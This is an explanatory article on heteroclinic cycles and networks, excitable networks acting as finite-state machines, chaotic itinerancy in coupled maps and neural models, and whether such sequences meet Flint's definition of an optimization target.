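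A community with only species 1 and 2 shows that the arrow from 1 to 2 has become a connection. An equilibrium with both species present, stable or unstable, would need a₂₁y₂ = a₁₂y₁. Since a₁₂ is positive and a₂₁ is negative, no positive densities satisfy this equation. Species 2 can invade and species 1 cannot, so every mixture ends at species 2, as in the three-species model. The same argument covers the other four arrows.

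The argument fails if a graph has arrows in both directions between two states. The two species then settle into a stable mixture. For such graphs, Ashwin and Postlethwaite have a second method that uses one variable for each arrow and one more to record the current state. Neither method allows an arrow from a state to itself.

Both methods guarantee that the connections exist, but not that trajectories will stay near them. At a saddle with two successors, trajectories can also leave in directions that mix the two, where the equations may have additional saddles. Ashwin and Postlethwaite conjecture that a larger network that includes these routes is asymptotically stable if every decay rate exceeds every growth rate. The table above meets this condition. Their simulations support the conjecture, and the simulated trajectories spent little time near the additional saddles.

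Branching networks also appear in equations that were not written to match a graph. In *Heteroclinic networks in an ensemble of generalized Lotka-Volterra elements*, Korotkov, Syundyukova and colleagues (2025) studied four elements with only two coupling strengths between them. Several elements can be active at once. They found 21 possible cycles of six, eight or ten states, which combine into six different networks. The two coupling strengths and the elements' excitation threshold determine which network exists.

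### How noise and inputs choose the branch

Without noise, the four-species community with these rates settles on one cycle. If species 3 outcompetes species 4 in the first round, species 4 becomes rarer with every round. With noise, species 3 and 4 are both at about the noise level when the community reaches saddle 2. Their growth rates are equal, so each outcompetes the other about half the time, and the community switches between the two cycles at random.

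Unequal growth rates favour the faster species, and the advantage grows as the noise weakens. Ashwin and Postlethwaite use Armbruster and colleagues' result that the probability of the slower species winning is proportional to the noise level raised to the power (faster rate)/(slower rate) − 1. The stability index has the same exponent, because the slower species wins only when noise puts the community inside that species' cusp. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the probability is proportional to the noise level itself, so at a noise level of 10⁻⁶ the community almost never takes the slower branch. If the rates are nearly equal, the community can take either branch under any realistic noise.

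They tested the formula on a graph with eight states. State 1 leads to state 2, which branches to 3 or 4. State 3 branches to 5 or 6, state 4 branches to 7 or 8, and states 5 to 8 lead back to state 1. The growth rates at each branch were 1.99 and 1.85, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.076. In simulations of 5,000 rounds at each of seven noise levels, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹, the exponents at the three branches were 0.072, 0.074 and 0.073. With exponents this small, making the noise a million times weaker only reduces the use of the slower branch to about a third of its previous level.

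A deliberate input, rather than chance, can determine which species wins. In the four-species network with equal growth rates and noise of 10⁻⁶, adding species 4 at 10⁻⁵ of the threshold as the community arrives at saddle 2 makes species 4 almost certain to win. The same input halfway through the stay is usually too late, because species 3 has already grown to about a thousandth of the threshold.

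### When the choice depends on earlier states

In the four-species network, each choice at saddle 2 is independent of the previous one. The loser and the displaced winner both decay below the noise level before the community returns, so the state holds no trace of which branch it took. But if a species declines more slowly at a saddle than the next one grows, its density is still above the noise level when the community leaves that saddle. This species may then still be more common than its rival when the community returns to the branch point. Researchers call this effect lift-off.

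Ashwin and Postlethwaite produced it in the eight-state network, at a noise level of 10⁻⁵. After the community visits states 3 and 5, species 3 declines at a rate of 0.8 at saddle 5, while species 1 grows at 1.98. Species 3 is therefore at about (10⁻⁵)^(0.8/1.98) ≈ 0.01 when the community leaves saddle 5, ignoring constant factors. At saddle 1, species 3 again declines at 0.8 while species 2 grows at 2, so species 3 falls to about 0.0001. It is still at ten times the noise level when the community reaches the branch at state 2.

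The trace had a large effect on which branch the community took. Over nearly 8,000 rounds, the community went to state 3 in 95 per cent of cases after a round through state 5, compared with 76 to 78 per cent after a round through state 6, 7 or 8. Ashwin and Postlethwaite then raised the decay rate of species 3 at saddle 1 from 0.8 to 1.3, which reduces the trace to about half the noise level. The community now went to state 3 in 71 or 72 per cent of cases, whichever state it had come from.

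In the first version, an observer has to know the previous round as well as the present saddle to predict the next state. The full list of densities still determines the probabilities, because the memory is stored in the density of a species too rare to notice. Such a memory can last only so long, because it requires weak decay along the way, whereas an attracting network requires decay that is strong on average. Ashwin and Postlethwaite conjecture that the memory cannot span more states than the longest cycle in the network.

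### Excitable networks and computation

A network of saddles moves from state to state even without input, which is inconvenient if each state must hold information until something happens. An excitable network stays in each state until a push arrives. Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2015), in *Designing heteroclinic and excitable networks in phase space using two populations*, give one set of equations that can produce either kind of network from any finite graph without arrows from a state to itself.

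The equations have a variable p for each state and a switch y for each arrow. In state i, pᵢ is 1 and the other p variables are 0. If the other switches are off, the switch on an arrow that leaves state i follows

dy/dt = −y((y² − 1)² + A − Bpᵢ²).

When the system is in state i, a very small y grows at a rate of B − A − 1. With A = 0.5 and B = 1.8 the rate is 0.3, so the state is a saddle. With the same A and B = 1.49 the rate is −0.01, so a very small y decays. But the term (y² − 1)² falls as y increases from zero, and once y exceeds about 0.07 the bracket becomes negative. The switch then turns on and drives the system to the state at the other end of the arrow. There pᵢ is close to 0, so the bracket is positive for every y and the switch turns off again.

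This arrangement can act as a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed list of states in which the present state and the latest input determine the next state. The inputs are brief pulses to the switches. A pulse to the switch on the arrow from 2 to 4 moves the system to state 4 if it is in state 2. In any other state the same pulse dies out, because a switch can grow only when the system is in the state where its arrow starts. In a ring of three states, each input can be a weak pulse, just above the threshold, to all three switches at once. Only the switch on the arrow leaving the present state turns on, and the other two fade before the transition is complete. The ring therefore advances one state per pulse and counts pulses in threes.

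Ashwin and Postlethwaite propose this use of small impulses but do not build a particular machine. They also point out that the design is wasteful, since only one state variable is active at a time. Ten ordinary on–off memory cells can represent 1,024 states, but this network would need 1,024 state variables, plus a switch for every arrow.

Choosing between saddles and stable states means balancing sensitivity to weak inputs against resistance to noise. A designer can use both kinds of state in one network by choosing A and B separately for each arrow. For example, the network could move automatically from one state to the next, then stay there until a signal arrives.

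### Sequences that govern other sequences

Some sequences have more than one level. For example, an animal may repeat one pattern of movements for a while and then change to another. *Design of Hierarchical Excitable Networks* (von der Gracht and Lohse, 2026) extends the graph construction to these sequences. A top-level graph has one state for each lower-level graph, and the top-level state determines which lower-level sequence is active.

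They build every level with the simplex method, their name for the first construction of 2013. They then multiply the equations of each lower-level network by a coupling function, which equals 1 when the top-level system is at the corresponding saddle and falls smoothly to 0 a short distance away. While a lower-level network is inactive, all its variables decay towards zero. When the top-level system returns to that saddle, they grow again and the sequence resumes.

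The top level must run much more slowly than the lower-level networks. If it is too fast, it moves on before the active lower-level network has made a single transition. In their simulations, von der Gracht and Lohse multiplied the speed of the top level by 0.1 and that of an active lower-level network by 200. In one simulation, the top level cycled through three states. The first state activated a cycle of three states, the second a similar cycle in the opposite direction, and the third a Kirk–Silber network.

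The Kirk–Silber network went around its first cycle once, switched to the second, and followed only the second whenever it became active again. The inactive periods did not undo the switch because all the network's variables decay at the same rate, which leaves their ratios unchanged. In another simulation, the network was at the top level and controlled four lower-level cycles. It again switched once, after which one of the four no longer appeared in the sequence.

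The name "excitable" is slightly misleading here, since the transitions between lower-level networks have a threshold of zero and happen without any push. Von der Gracht and Lohse use it because the trajectories that arrive at one lower-level network cannot be traced back to the previous one. Some variables grow without limit when these trajectories are followed backwards in time, so the trajectories are not heteroclinic connections.

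They prove that the prescribed transitions exist for graphs without self-arrows or two-way arrows, but not that the complete network attracts nearby trajectories, although the simulations suggest that it does. The lower-level variables do not appear in the top-level equations, so the top level changes the pattern at the same moment whether or not the current pattern has finished a round.

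## Chaotic itinerancy: wandering among nearly stable states

In the networks described so far, each state has one or a few possible successors, which the system reaches along known routes. Other systems also linger near one ordered state after another, but they move chaotically between these states and usually visit them in no predictable order. Researchers call this chaotic itinerancy.

Ikeda, Tsuda and Kaneko found chaotic itinerancy independently around the end of the 1980s, as Tsuda recounts in *Chaotic itinerancy* (2013). Ikeda was studying a model of light in a device with delayed feedback, which moved among several modes of oscillation. Tsuda had a model neural network that recalled one stored memory after another instead of settling on one. Kaneko was simulating groups of chaotic units that all influenced one another. Together with Davis, they compared their results and gave the common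 pattern its name. They used the term "attractor ruin" for a place that holds a trajectory for a while, as an attractor would, and then lets it escape.

### Units that cluster and separate

Kaneko's model is the easiest to work through. It has N identical units, each with a value between −1 and 1 that changes in steps:

xₙ₊₁(i) = (1 − ε)f(xₙ(i)) + (ε/N) Σⱼ f(xₙ(j)), where f(x) = 1 − ax².

The function f is the logistic map, which is chaotic for many values of a between 1.4 and 2. When it is chaotic, two uncoupled units that start almost equal soon differ. But the coupling pulls the units together by replacing a fraction ε of each unit's next value with the average over all units.

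Subtracting the equations for two units shows how these tendencies compete. The average is the same for both units and cancels out, so a small gap d between two units near x becomes −2a(1 − ε)x·d at the next step. With a = 1.64 and ε = 0.1, the size of the gap is multiplied by 2.95|x|. It shrinks while the units are within 0.34 of zero and grows while they are further away. Two units stay in step if the gap shrinks on average.

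A gap of exactly zero stays zero for any values of a and ε. Units in step therefore stay in step unless something disturbs them, just as an absent species stays absent in the ecological model. A group of units in step is called a cluster.

*On the Strength of Attractors in a High-dimensional System* (Kaneko, 1998) distinguishes four regimes, which appear in this order as *a* increases. In the coherent regime, all units form one cluster. In the ordered regime, every attractor has only a few clusters. The partially ordered regime has many different attractors, most of them with many clusters. In the turbulent regime, no two units are synchronized. For ten units and ε = 0.1, the ordered regime ends at about *a* = 1.65 and the partially ordered regime at about *a* = 1.68.

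Chaotic itinerancy typically occurs in the partially ordered regime. Kaneko and Tsuda (2003), in *Chaotic Itinerancy*, describe an example in which the units form two clusters for a while. Two numbers then describe the state, so the trajectory stays near a two-dimensional plane. It often leaves this plane when the two clusters nearly synchronize. All units then follow nearly the same chaotic map, which is less stable than the two-cluster motion, and they soon scatter. The number of effective dimensions falls from two to about one before rising towards N. After a period of disordered motion, the units fall back into clusters, often different ones.

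In the laboratory, Kiss and Hudson built an array of chaotic electrochemical oscillators, each coupled to all the others, and saw clusters form and dissolve. Kaneko and Tsuda report that the results are remarkably similar to those of the coupled maps.

### What makes an attractor a ruin

The name suggests an attractor that has recently lost its stability. If the instability is strong, nothing of the attractor remains and the motion is turbulent. If it is weak, trajectories still approach the former attractor from many directions but eventually escape. Itinerancy requires attraction and escape to roughly balance, so many Lyapunov exponents are close to zero in the simulations that Kaneko and Tsuda survey.

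Kaneko proposed that attractor ruins are Milnor attractors, which capture a positive volume of starting states even though arbitrarily small pushes may drive the system away. To find them, Kaneko gave each unit of a system on an attractor a small random push and checked whether the system returned. For ten units with a = 1.64, the main attractors were these:

| Cluster sizes | Share of starting states | Range of pushes from which the system always returns |
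|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 6.3% | up to about 0.01 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 15% | up to about 0.0012 |
| 3 and seven single units | 42% | none |
| 2, 2 and six single units | 29% | none |

The last two are Milnor attractors, and together they capture 71 per cent of the starting states. The system returns to them after most very small pushes, but not all, because stability near an attractor and attraction from a distance can change separately. As *a* increases, some states close to the attractor begin to escape, while the attraction of distant states hardly changes.

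At about a = 1.66, all the attractors that Kaneko detected for ten units were Milnor attractors. Pushing the system off one attractor often sends it to another, typically when a unit joins a cluster, leaves it or changes places with a unit elsewhere. Many of these transitions go in only one direction. Kaneko regards motion over a network of such transitions as an idealised form of chaotic itinerancy.

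This account is incomplete because a trajectory that converges to a Milnor attractor stays there unless something disturbs it, so the network needs at least a little noise. Kaneko and Tsuda reply that convergence takes infinitely long and that the trajectory may be pushed away first, but something must still push it. In the 2013 article, Tsuda acknowledges the problem and uses the term "attractor ruin" to include the states that appear just after an attractor loses its stability.

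Tsuda and Umemura (2003), in *Chaotic itinerancy generated by coupling of Milnor attractors*, show how the wandering can continue without noise. Their basic map, like Milnor's, moves a point forwards round a circle, but it has two rest points instead of one. They couple five copies in a ring, each to its neighbours.

At a coupling of 0.08885, the combined system has five attracting tori, which here are closed curves on which the motion never exactly repeats. At 0.088858, the tori are no longer stable. Without any external noise, the trajectory follows one of the old curves for a while, leaves it, moves chaotically, and then follows the same curve or another one.

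The time the trajectory spends at a ruin has a roughly exponential distribution, with one decay rate for stays of up to about 180 steps and a rate about nine times lower for longer ones. After a chaotic excursion of less than about 120 steps, the trajectory is more likely to reach some tori than others. After a longer excursion, it is about equally likely to reach any of the five, so its destination depends almost not at all on where it came from. With ten maps instead of five, Tsuda and Umemura found only temporary itinerancy.

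### Why there is no accepted definition

Mierski and Pilarczyk (2025), in *Analysis of the Chaotic Itinerancy Phenomenon Using Entropy and Clustering*, point out that chaotic itinerancy still has no rigorous definition. One difficulty is that the standard examples fit the same description but have different mechanisms. Their ruins may be equilibria, periodic orbits, tori or chaotic sets. Some models need noise and others do not. Residence times follow an exponential law in some models and a power law in others. Kaneko and Tsuda also apply the term to frictionless mechanical systems, which have no attractors in the usual sense and therefore no ruins in the literal sense.

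The usual description is also imprecise, because researchers haven't agreed how long a stay must last or how many dimensions the excursions must have. Defining itinerancy in terms of a network of Milnor attractors would be more precise, but it would exclude cases such as the five tori after they lose their stability. Tsuda has proposed five mathematical scenarios for itinerancy and leaves open whether there are others.

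### Why Milnor attractors become common

In systems with few dimensions, Milnor attractors that are not asymptotically stable usually exist only at exact parameter values, where an attractor just touches the boundary of its own basin. *Prevalence of Milnor Attractors and Chaotic Itinerancy in 'High'-dimensional Dynamical Systems*, by Kaneko, reports that they become common in larger systems. The share of starting states that lead to them, averaged over values of the parameter *a* from 1.55 to 1.72, rises clearly as the system grows from about 5 to 10 units and then levels off.

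Kaneko explains this with a counting argument. If each of N units has its own threshold, with one outcome below it and another above, the thresholds divide the state space into 2^N boxes. An attractor in the middle of a box is then as far from the nearest wall as it would be with one unit. With coupling, a boundary between basins can depend on all the units at once. Because the units are identical, swapping them turns one piece of the boundary into another, and the number of pieces grows roughly like (N − 1)! as N increases.

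(N − 1)! is smaller than 2^N for five units (24 versus 32), but larger for six (120 versus 64) and much larger for ten (362,880 versus 1,024). Beyond about six units, the pieces of boundary therefore become so crowded that one of them is likely to touch an attractor.

An earlier version of the argument was based on the number of attractors instead of the number of boundaries, on the assumption that crowded attractors destabilise one another. Kaneko rejected it because, in simulations, Milnor attractors remained dominant after the total number of attractors had fallen sharply, and only a few of them captured almost the whole state space. The version based on boundaries avoids this problem because boundaries may remain after their attractors have disappeared.

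Kaneko calls the explanation rough, and its threshold depends heavily on the number of ranges assumed for each unit. With three ranges instead of two, the factorial would not overtake 3^N until N = 9. With four, it would not overtake 4^N until N = 12. The argument also applies mainly to systems in which every unit affects every other. Units with slightly different parameters still produce Milnor attractors, and the attractors' share again rises between 5 and 10 units, but it seems to be smaller than for identical units.

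Kaneko also suggests a link with the traditional estimate that human short-term memory holds seven items, give or take two. Bick and Rabinovich's calculation for heteroclinic channels gave about the same number for a different reason, so the agreement is weak evidence for either explanation.

The result is about how common Milnor attractors are and does not set a minimum system size for itinerancy. Mierski and Pilarczyk found itinerancy in Kaneko's model with only three units, and cite other work that found it in two coupled maps of a different kind.

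### Detecting itinerancy

Researchers have mostly identified itinerancy by looking at simulations. Tsuda and Umemura suggested very slow convergence of the largest Lyapunov exponent as a numerical sign. In their system, the mean squared error of the estimated exponent after t steps shrinks like t^−0.8, so reducing it tenfold takes about 18 times as many steps. In ordinary chaos with rapidly fading correlations, it takes at most ten times as many.

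Mierski and Pilarczyk instead look directly for the periods when the system stays near one state. Their main example has three units, each following a map with a = 2. They divide the range of each unit into 100 bins and calculate the entropy of its values in a moving window of 201 steps. Entropy measures how evenly the values are spread. A unit that cycles through four values has an entropy of 2 bits, and one whose values are spread evenly over all the bins has 6.6 bits. Entropy stays high in ordinary chaos and low on a periodic orbit, but it rises and falls in itinerancy. The variance of the entropy was greatest at a coupling of about 0.2574.

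At that coupling, Mierski and Pilarczyk recorded 20,000 steps and applied HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and leaves scattered points unassigned. It found 12 groups and left 29 per cent of the points unassigned. The trajectory nearly always passed through the groups in fixed sequences of four, so they merged the groups into three ruins, each resembling an orbit of period 4. Since the units are identical, the three ruins are probably the same pattern with a different unit as the odd one out in each.

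They then corrected isolated points that the algorithm seemed to have misclassified. The average stays at the three ruins lasted 60, 74 and 54 steps, but the medians were only 11, 8 and 8. A typical visit lasted two or three rounds of the orbit, while a few lasted hundreds of steps. The coefficients of variation were between 1.7 and 3.1, well above the 1 for hops over a barrier. Some of the shortest visits may still be misclassified points, which would exaggerate the spread.

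Finally, Mierski and Pilarczyk tested the sequence of visits. They found no correlation between the lengths of successive stays, no drift in these lengths over time and no detectable pattern in the order in which the ruins were visited. Noise-driven hops could give the same results, so the tests could not identify the source of irregularity in a laboratory recording. In a noiseless simulation, any irregularity must come from the equations.

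Just above this coupling, from 0.2576 onwards, the wandering stops and the trajectory settles on one of several stable periodic orbits. Mierski and Pilarczyk call this coherent motion, but the three units cannot all be in step. When a = 2, a small gap between synchronised units grows on average by a factor of 2(1 − ε) per step, here about 1.48, so full synchrony is unstable for any coupling below 0.5.

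Mierski and Pilarczyk also automated the search and scanned 9,680 combinations of a and ε. Itinerancy was clearest in a slanted band running from about a = 1.6 with almost no coupling to a = 2 with a coupling of about 0.2. Excursions between ruins were long there, and at least one ruin had more than one dimension. The band matches a regime that Kaneko had sketched by eye in 1990. The main example lies outside the band, in a region where excursions rarely average more than 10 steps, although the example's excursions averaged 27.

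Computer arithmetic can also make a simulation show an attractor that the exact equations don't have. If two units happen to agree to the last stored digit, they stay equal forever, even where synchrony is unstable.

### Tsuda's case for a role in memory

A Hopfield network settles into one memory and stays there. In *Toward an interpretation of dynamic neural activity*, Tsuda (2001) argues that the brain needs less rigid dynamics. Tsuda's model adds inhibitory neurons that temporarily suppress the pattern the network has just recalled. At each step, a neuron randomly either responds to its inputs or repeats its last output. For suitable probabilities, the network moves chaotically from memory to memory.

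Tsuda claims several advantages for this wandering. Similar memories tend to follow one another, so the network can search for a memory from partial information more efficiently than by random jumps. An input close to a stored memory retrieves that memory, while an unfamiliar input starts the wandering. The network can also learn while it recalls, because it never stays in one state long enough for learning to strengthen that state alone. In simulations, it could store about 50 per cent more memories with itinerancy than without. Noise-driven jumps between memories gave no such increase, which is good evidence that the order of the transitions matters in this model.

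The proposal extends to episodic memory, the memory of personal experiences. Tsuda suggests that CA3, a region of the hippocampus with many recurrent connections, generates chains of memories by itinerancy, and that the neighbouring region CA1 stores each chain as a distinct pattern. This is a hypothesis based on the wiring of the two regions and on simulations.

The best-known biological evidence comes from Freeman's recordings of the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. After an animal had learned several odours, a familiar odour made the activity settle into a characteristic rhythm, while an unfamiliar one made it wander chaotically among the learned patterns, much as in Tsuda's model. Sasaki and colleagues (2007) saw cultured CA3 tissue switch irregularly among five kinds of activity under one drug. A drug with the opposite effect stopped the switching and tended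 to leave the tissue in one of the five.

Neither result establishes chaotic itinerancy. Freeman attributed the transitions in the olfactory bulb to changes in the whole set of attractors. Tsuda concedes that if these changes are sudden, there are probably no ruins, and the activity jumps from one attractor to another. The cultured tissue could likewise have five true attractors and enough noise to move it between them. Recanatesi and colleagues' model of the rats' motor cortex works this way.

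Tsuda proposes plotting the network's state at each step against its state at the previous step. In the itinerant model, the points lie close to a curve, especially when the memories are similar, whereas noise-driven transitions scatter them. But a brain recording covers only a tiny part of the system and contains its own noise, so even deterministic transitions might not produce a visible curve.

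Deterministic itinerancy and noise-driven switching also overlap in the model itself. Without the random terms, Tsuda's network would end up in one of its Milnor attractors. Tsuda acknowledges the criticism that "chaotic" brain activity may not be chaotic in the mathematical sense, and replies that an excitable system with noise can produce nearly the same behaviour. Including noise makes the proposal more realistic but harder to distinguish from noise-driven switching. The clearest test would be to reduce the noise, which would make noise-driven hops between attractors exponentially rarer, while deterministic itinerancy would continue. So far this test has been practical only in simulations.

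In the 2013 article, Tsuda suggests that heteroclinic cycles serve movement, while itinerancy serves perception and thought. He compares Rabinovich and colleagues' estimate of e(N − 1)! possible cycles with 2^N states, and expects itinerancy once the cycles outnumber the states. But having many possible cycles doesn't make any one of them chaotic. Rabinovich and colleagues simulated a reproducible sequence with 20 groups of neurons, even though 19! is far greater than 2^20.

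### How the two kinds of itinerary differ

| | Heteroclinic cycle | Chaotic itinerancy |
|---|---|---|
| States visited | saddles, usually equilibria | ruins, often periodic orbits, tori or chaotic sets |
| Order | fixed | usually unpredictable, though some successors may be more likely |
| What makes the system leave | growth along the saddle's unstable direction | instability of the ruin, followed by a chaotic excursion |
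| Length of stays without noise | increases steadily if the cycle attracts | irregular, with no steady increase |
| Effect of weak noise | limits the stays but preserves the order | can cause an exit, change the next state or end the wandering |

Kaneko and Tsuda place heteroclinic cycles and chaotic itinerancy on one scale, according to how well the current state predicts the next. A heteroclinic cycle is at one end because only one curve leads out of each saddle. Kaneko's coupled maps are near the other end when the excursions are long, because the units pass through so many disordered states that little trace of the previous clusters remains. Models with fewer connections between units lie in between. For example, an atmospheric model by Itoh and Kimoto wanders among several weather patterns but has preferred routes between them. A branching heteroclinic network with noise is also unpredictable,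 but only at its branch points.

Tsuda and Umemura conclude that their itinerant system, unlike an attracting heteroclinic cycle, has fixed long-run averages, but estimating them from a single run would take impractically long.

The effect of noise on itinerancy depends on which attractors remain. If the system has both robust and Milnor attractors, very weak noise can move it from a Milnor attractor to a robust one, where it stays. Somewhat stronger noise can drive it out again, and it may then return to a Milnor attractor, because these often attract trajectories from further away. In Kaneko's simulations with ten units and a = 1.64, the pattern with one cluster of three and seven single units captured the most trajectories when the noise amplitude was about 0.04, even though the slightest push can dislodge the system from it.

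## Does a sequence of states meet the definition of a target?

Flint's definition requires a target set smaller than its basin of attraction, and a tendency to move towards that set even after the system is pushed. An attracting heteroclinic cycle meets both requirements, provided the target is the whole circuit rather than any one saddle. Noisy channels, branching networks and chaotic itinerancy meet them only in part, or only for certain choices of target.

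### Four systems against the definition

The circuit in the three-species model is a closed curve, so it has no volume, while its basin is nearly the whole state space. After almost any push that leaves all three species present, the community heads back towards the circuit. It never reaches the circuit, but Flint's program never reaches the exact square root of two either, only getting as close as the computer's number format allows.

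Steady immigration replaces the circuit with a limit cycle, but a narrow tube around the circuit survives weak immigration and is still a small target. Less than 0.1 per cent by volume of all communities with densities between 0 and 1 lie within 0.01 of the circuit.

Continuous noise keeps the community fluctuating around the circuit, so the target has to be a tube around the circuit. The community may leave the tube after an unusually large fluctuation, but it returns. A closed channel with weak noise therefore meets the definition of a target, if a tendency means what the community does nearly all the time.

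An open channel, such as a neural response that runs once along a chain of saddles, does not meet the definition because trajectories leave the channel at the far end. If the chain ends at a stable equilibrium, that equilibrium is itself a target and the chain is only the route to it. Flint suggests that one could require a tendency towards the target only up to some time T, because every real machine eventually runs down. The channel would then count as a target until the trajectory leaves it, but the time spent near each saddle varies from run to run, so no single T would fit every run.

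In the four-species network, where the community cycles through species 1, 2, 3 or through 1, 2, 4, the target could be one cycle or both. One cycle alone is not robust, because however close the community is to it, an arbitrarily small push near the shared connection may move the community to the other cycle, sometimes permanently. Both cycles together qualify as a target if the network attracts nearby states. The community then ends up on one cycle or the other, much as Flint's tree ends up in one of many full-grown forms.

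A single cycle is easy to retarget because it is not robust. A few individuals of species 4 at the right moment can redirect the community. Flint's robot is easy to retarget in a better way, because changing its memory gives it a new goal but pushing the vase leaves its goal unchanged. In the network, intended signals and accidental pushes act on the same densities, so an accidental push can also easily make the network lose its target.

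The three-species community is hard to retarget because reversing the order in which its species dominate would require changing how every individual competes. In the neural model, a stimulus can reverse the order by adjusting the inhibition.

In chaotic itinerancy, the ruins are small, but the system keeps leaving them without any outside push. If the target also includes the excursions, it may be nearly as large as the basin. A single uncoupled unit with a = 2 is the extreme case because it wanders over the whole range from −1 to 1, leaving no wider set from which to converge. Coupling can confine the wandering, so one has to check the target's size in each case.

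Ruins that are still Milnor attractors are small targets, and without noise the system stays in them. But the slightest push can dislodge it.

*Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, says that optimization is in some sense impossible in ergodic systems, because their trajectories eventually spread out over the state space. A trajectory may still optimize temporarily. One that approaches a ruin does so in this sense, since for a while it moves from many possible states towards few.

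| System | Target set | Small target, large basin | Robustness | Retargetability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attracting cycle | the circuit | yes: a curve that attracts almost every mixture | returns after almost any push that leaves all species present | low for species, high for neurons with adjustable inhibition | passes as a set |
| Closed channel with weak noise | a tube around the circuit | yes | returns after pushes and survives weak immigration | as for the cycle | passes, as a tendency that holds nearly all the time |
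| Open channel | a tube around the chain | small, but trajectories leave at the end | the order survives small pushes | high if a stimulus sets the inhibition | fails, though a final resting state may pass |
| Branching network, one cycle | that cycle | small, but its basin has gaps arbitrarily close to it | a tiny push may switch cycles | high near the branch point | fails on robustness |
| Branching network, all cycles | the whole network | yes, if the network attracts | pushes change only the branch | as for the cycle | passes, with the branch left open |
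| Chaotic itinerancy | everything the trajectory keeps visiting | uncertain: the wandering may cover much of the basin | resumes wandering, unless a push sends it to a stable attractor | a push changes the next ruin but not the set | may fail on size |

### How the verdict depends on the state space

There is no agreed way to measure the size of a set of states, which the column on size requires. Volume would count too many attractors as small. If a flow shrinks every volume of states, all its attractors have zero volume, even chaotic ones that spread widely. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* treats low entropy as the counterpart of low measure for systems with noise. Entropy is low when a system spends most of its time in few of its possible states, so it would distinguish a narrow loop from a widely spread chaotic attractor.

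Both measures depend on the coordinates used to describe the states. *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors* (Gaunersdorfer, 1991) analyses one cycle by replacing small densities with their negative logarithms, which places the cycle at infinity. The three-species model behaves in the same way. Over the first four stays, the logarithm of the ratio of the next species' density on entry to the threshold fell from −6.9 to −10.4, −15.5 and −23.3. On a logarithmic scale, the community swings more and more widely and doesn't approach any state. The tube that filled less than 0.1 per cent of the cube has infinite volume on this scale.

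A coarser description also changes the answer. If we record only which species is dominant, there are three possible states, and the community keeps visiting all of them. The target set is then the whole state space, so the cycle does not meet the definition, for the same reason as Flint's capped bottle.

Irrelevant details have the opposite effect. If the description includes a thousand switches that some mechanism always resets to zero, each switch doubles the number of possible starting states and adds nothing to the target. Together they make the target 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller relative to the basin, even though the system is no better at reaching it.

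Robustness is also hard to reduce to one number. *draft the optimization toolbox* expresses doubt that a single intuitive measure exists, because one can disturb a system along so many dimensions. In the habitat that holds a million individuals, adding 10,000 of the dominant species hardly matters, but removing the last three members of the species due to dominate next ends the rotation.

One reply is to choose the state space according to the disturbances that matter, before looking at the result. Densities suit disturbances in which a person adds or removes individuals, and logarithms suit good and bad seasons, which multiply a population by some factor. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the verdict may still differ between the two. The order of dominance, however, is 1, 2, 3 in densities, in logarithms, in the coarse record and with the thousand switches added.

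### The same states in reverse

The target set doesn't include this order. Gaunersdorfer discusses a model of two populations of players, with two strategies in each, whose state is a point in a square. Let x and y be the shares of the two populations that use their second strategy, and take the equations

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + 0.5x − 2.5y),

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(−1.5 + 2.5x + 0.5y).

Every corner is a saddle with an expansion rate of 1 and a contraction rate of 1.5. The connections run along the sides, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), (0, 1) and back. The system approaches the square's boundary from every starting point inside the square except the centre.

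Exchanging x and y in both equations gives a second system. It still approaches the boundary from every interior point except the centre, with the same rates at every corner, but it goes round the square in the opposite direction, from (0, 0) to (0, 1) first. The two systems have the same target set and the same basin, so if a target is a set of states, they have the same target.

For a network that represents odours by the order in which neurons fire, this is a serious omission, since the order 1, 2, 3 may represent one odour and 1, 3, 2 another. By Flint's measure, a stimulus that turned the first sequence into the second would barely retarget the network. (In the Lotka–Volterra model, reversing the order bends the connections slightly, but the saddles stay where they are.)

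If success is defined only by the set of states, moving through the set in either direction counts as success. Anyone who also knows the rule of motion can work out the direction, and therefore the order, but that order is then part of the rule and not of the target.

Some state spaces do include the direction. A pendulum clock's state consists of an angle and a speed. A positive speed means that the angle is increasing, so the pendulum can follow its loop in only one direction. The densities of three species don't include this information. If we replace them with Flint's full physical description, the arrangement of atoms includes the genes that determine which species displaces which. The two directions then have different target sets, but only because the description of each state now includes the causes of the order.

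With the set as the target, a community can also meet the definition after its rotation has stopped. If someone removes species 3 while species 1 and 2 remain, the community ends with species 2 alone and stays there. This state is in the set, so by the definition the community has reached its target.

To include the order, a target has to be a set of trajectories. One way to define it is to record the saddles that the community visits and require the later part of the record to follow a given pattern, from a wide range of starting states and after pushes. If no saddle follows itself, three saddles allow 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536 records of ten visits. Only three of these repeat the order 1, 2, 3, one for each starting saddle. The target is then a small fraction of the possible records, even though the same coarse description made the set of states as large as the whole space.

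### Why long-run averages do not help

On an attracting heteroclinic cycle without noise, the share of time the system spends near each state never converges, as in the three-species model. The simpler approach of keeping to states and recording these shares therefore does not work there.

The limits of the swings follow from the stability ratio, here 1.5. Suppose a stay with species 1 dominant has just ended after a time T. The stay before it, with species 3, lasted T/1.5, the one before that, with species 2, lasted T/1.5², and the previous stay with species 1 lasted T/1.5³. All the stays so far add up to

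T(1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 3T,

and those with species 1 add up to

T(1 + 8/27 + 64/729 + …) = 27T/19.

Species 1 has therefore been dominant for 9/19 (0.47) of the time. During each of the next two stays, the total time grows by a factor of 1.5 while species 1 gains none, so its share falls to 6/19 (0.32) and then to 4/19 (0.21). After another stay with species 1, the share is back at 0.47. The hand-overs do not affect the result, because their share of the total time shrinks towards zero.

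For a stability ratio ρ, the share swings between ρ²/(1 + ρ + ρ²) and 1/(1 + ρ + ρ²). These limits are 0.37 and 0.30 when ρ is 1.1, and 0.69 and 0.08 when it is 3. The share doesn't settle with longer observation, because each swing takes ρ³ times as long as the one before.

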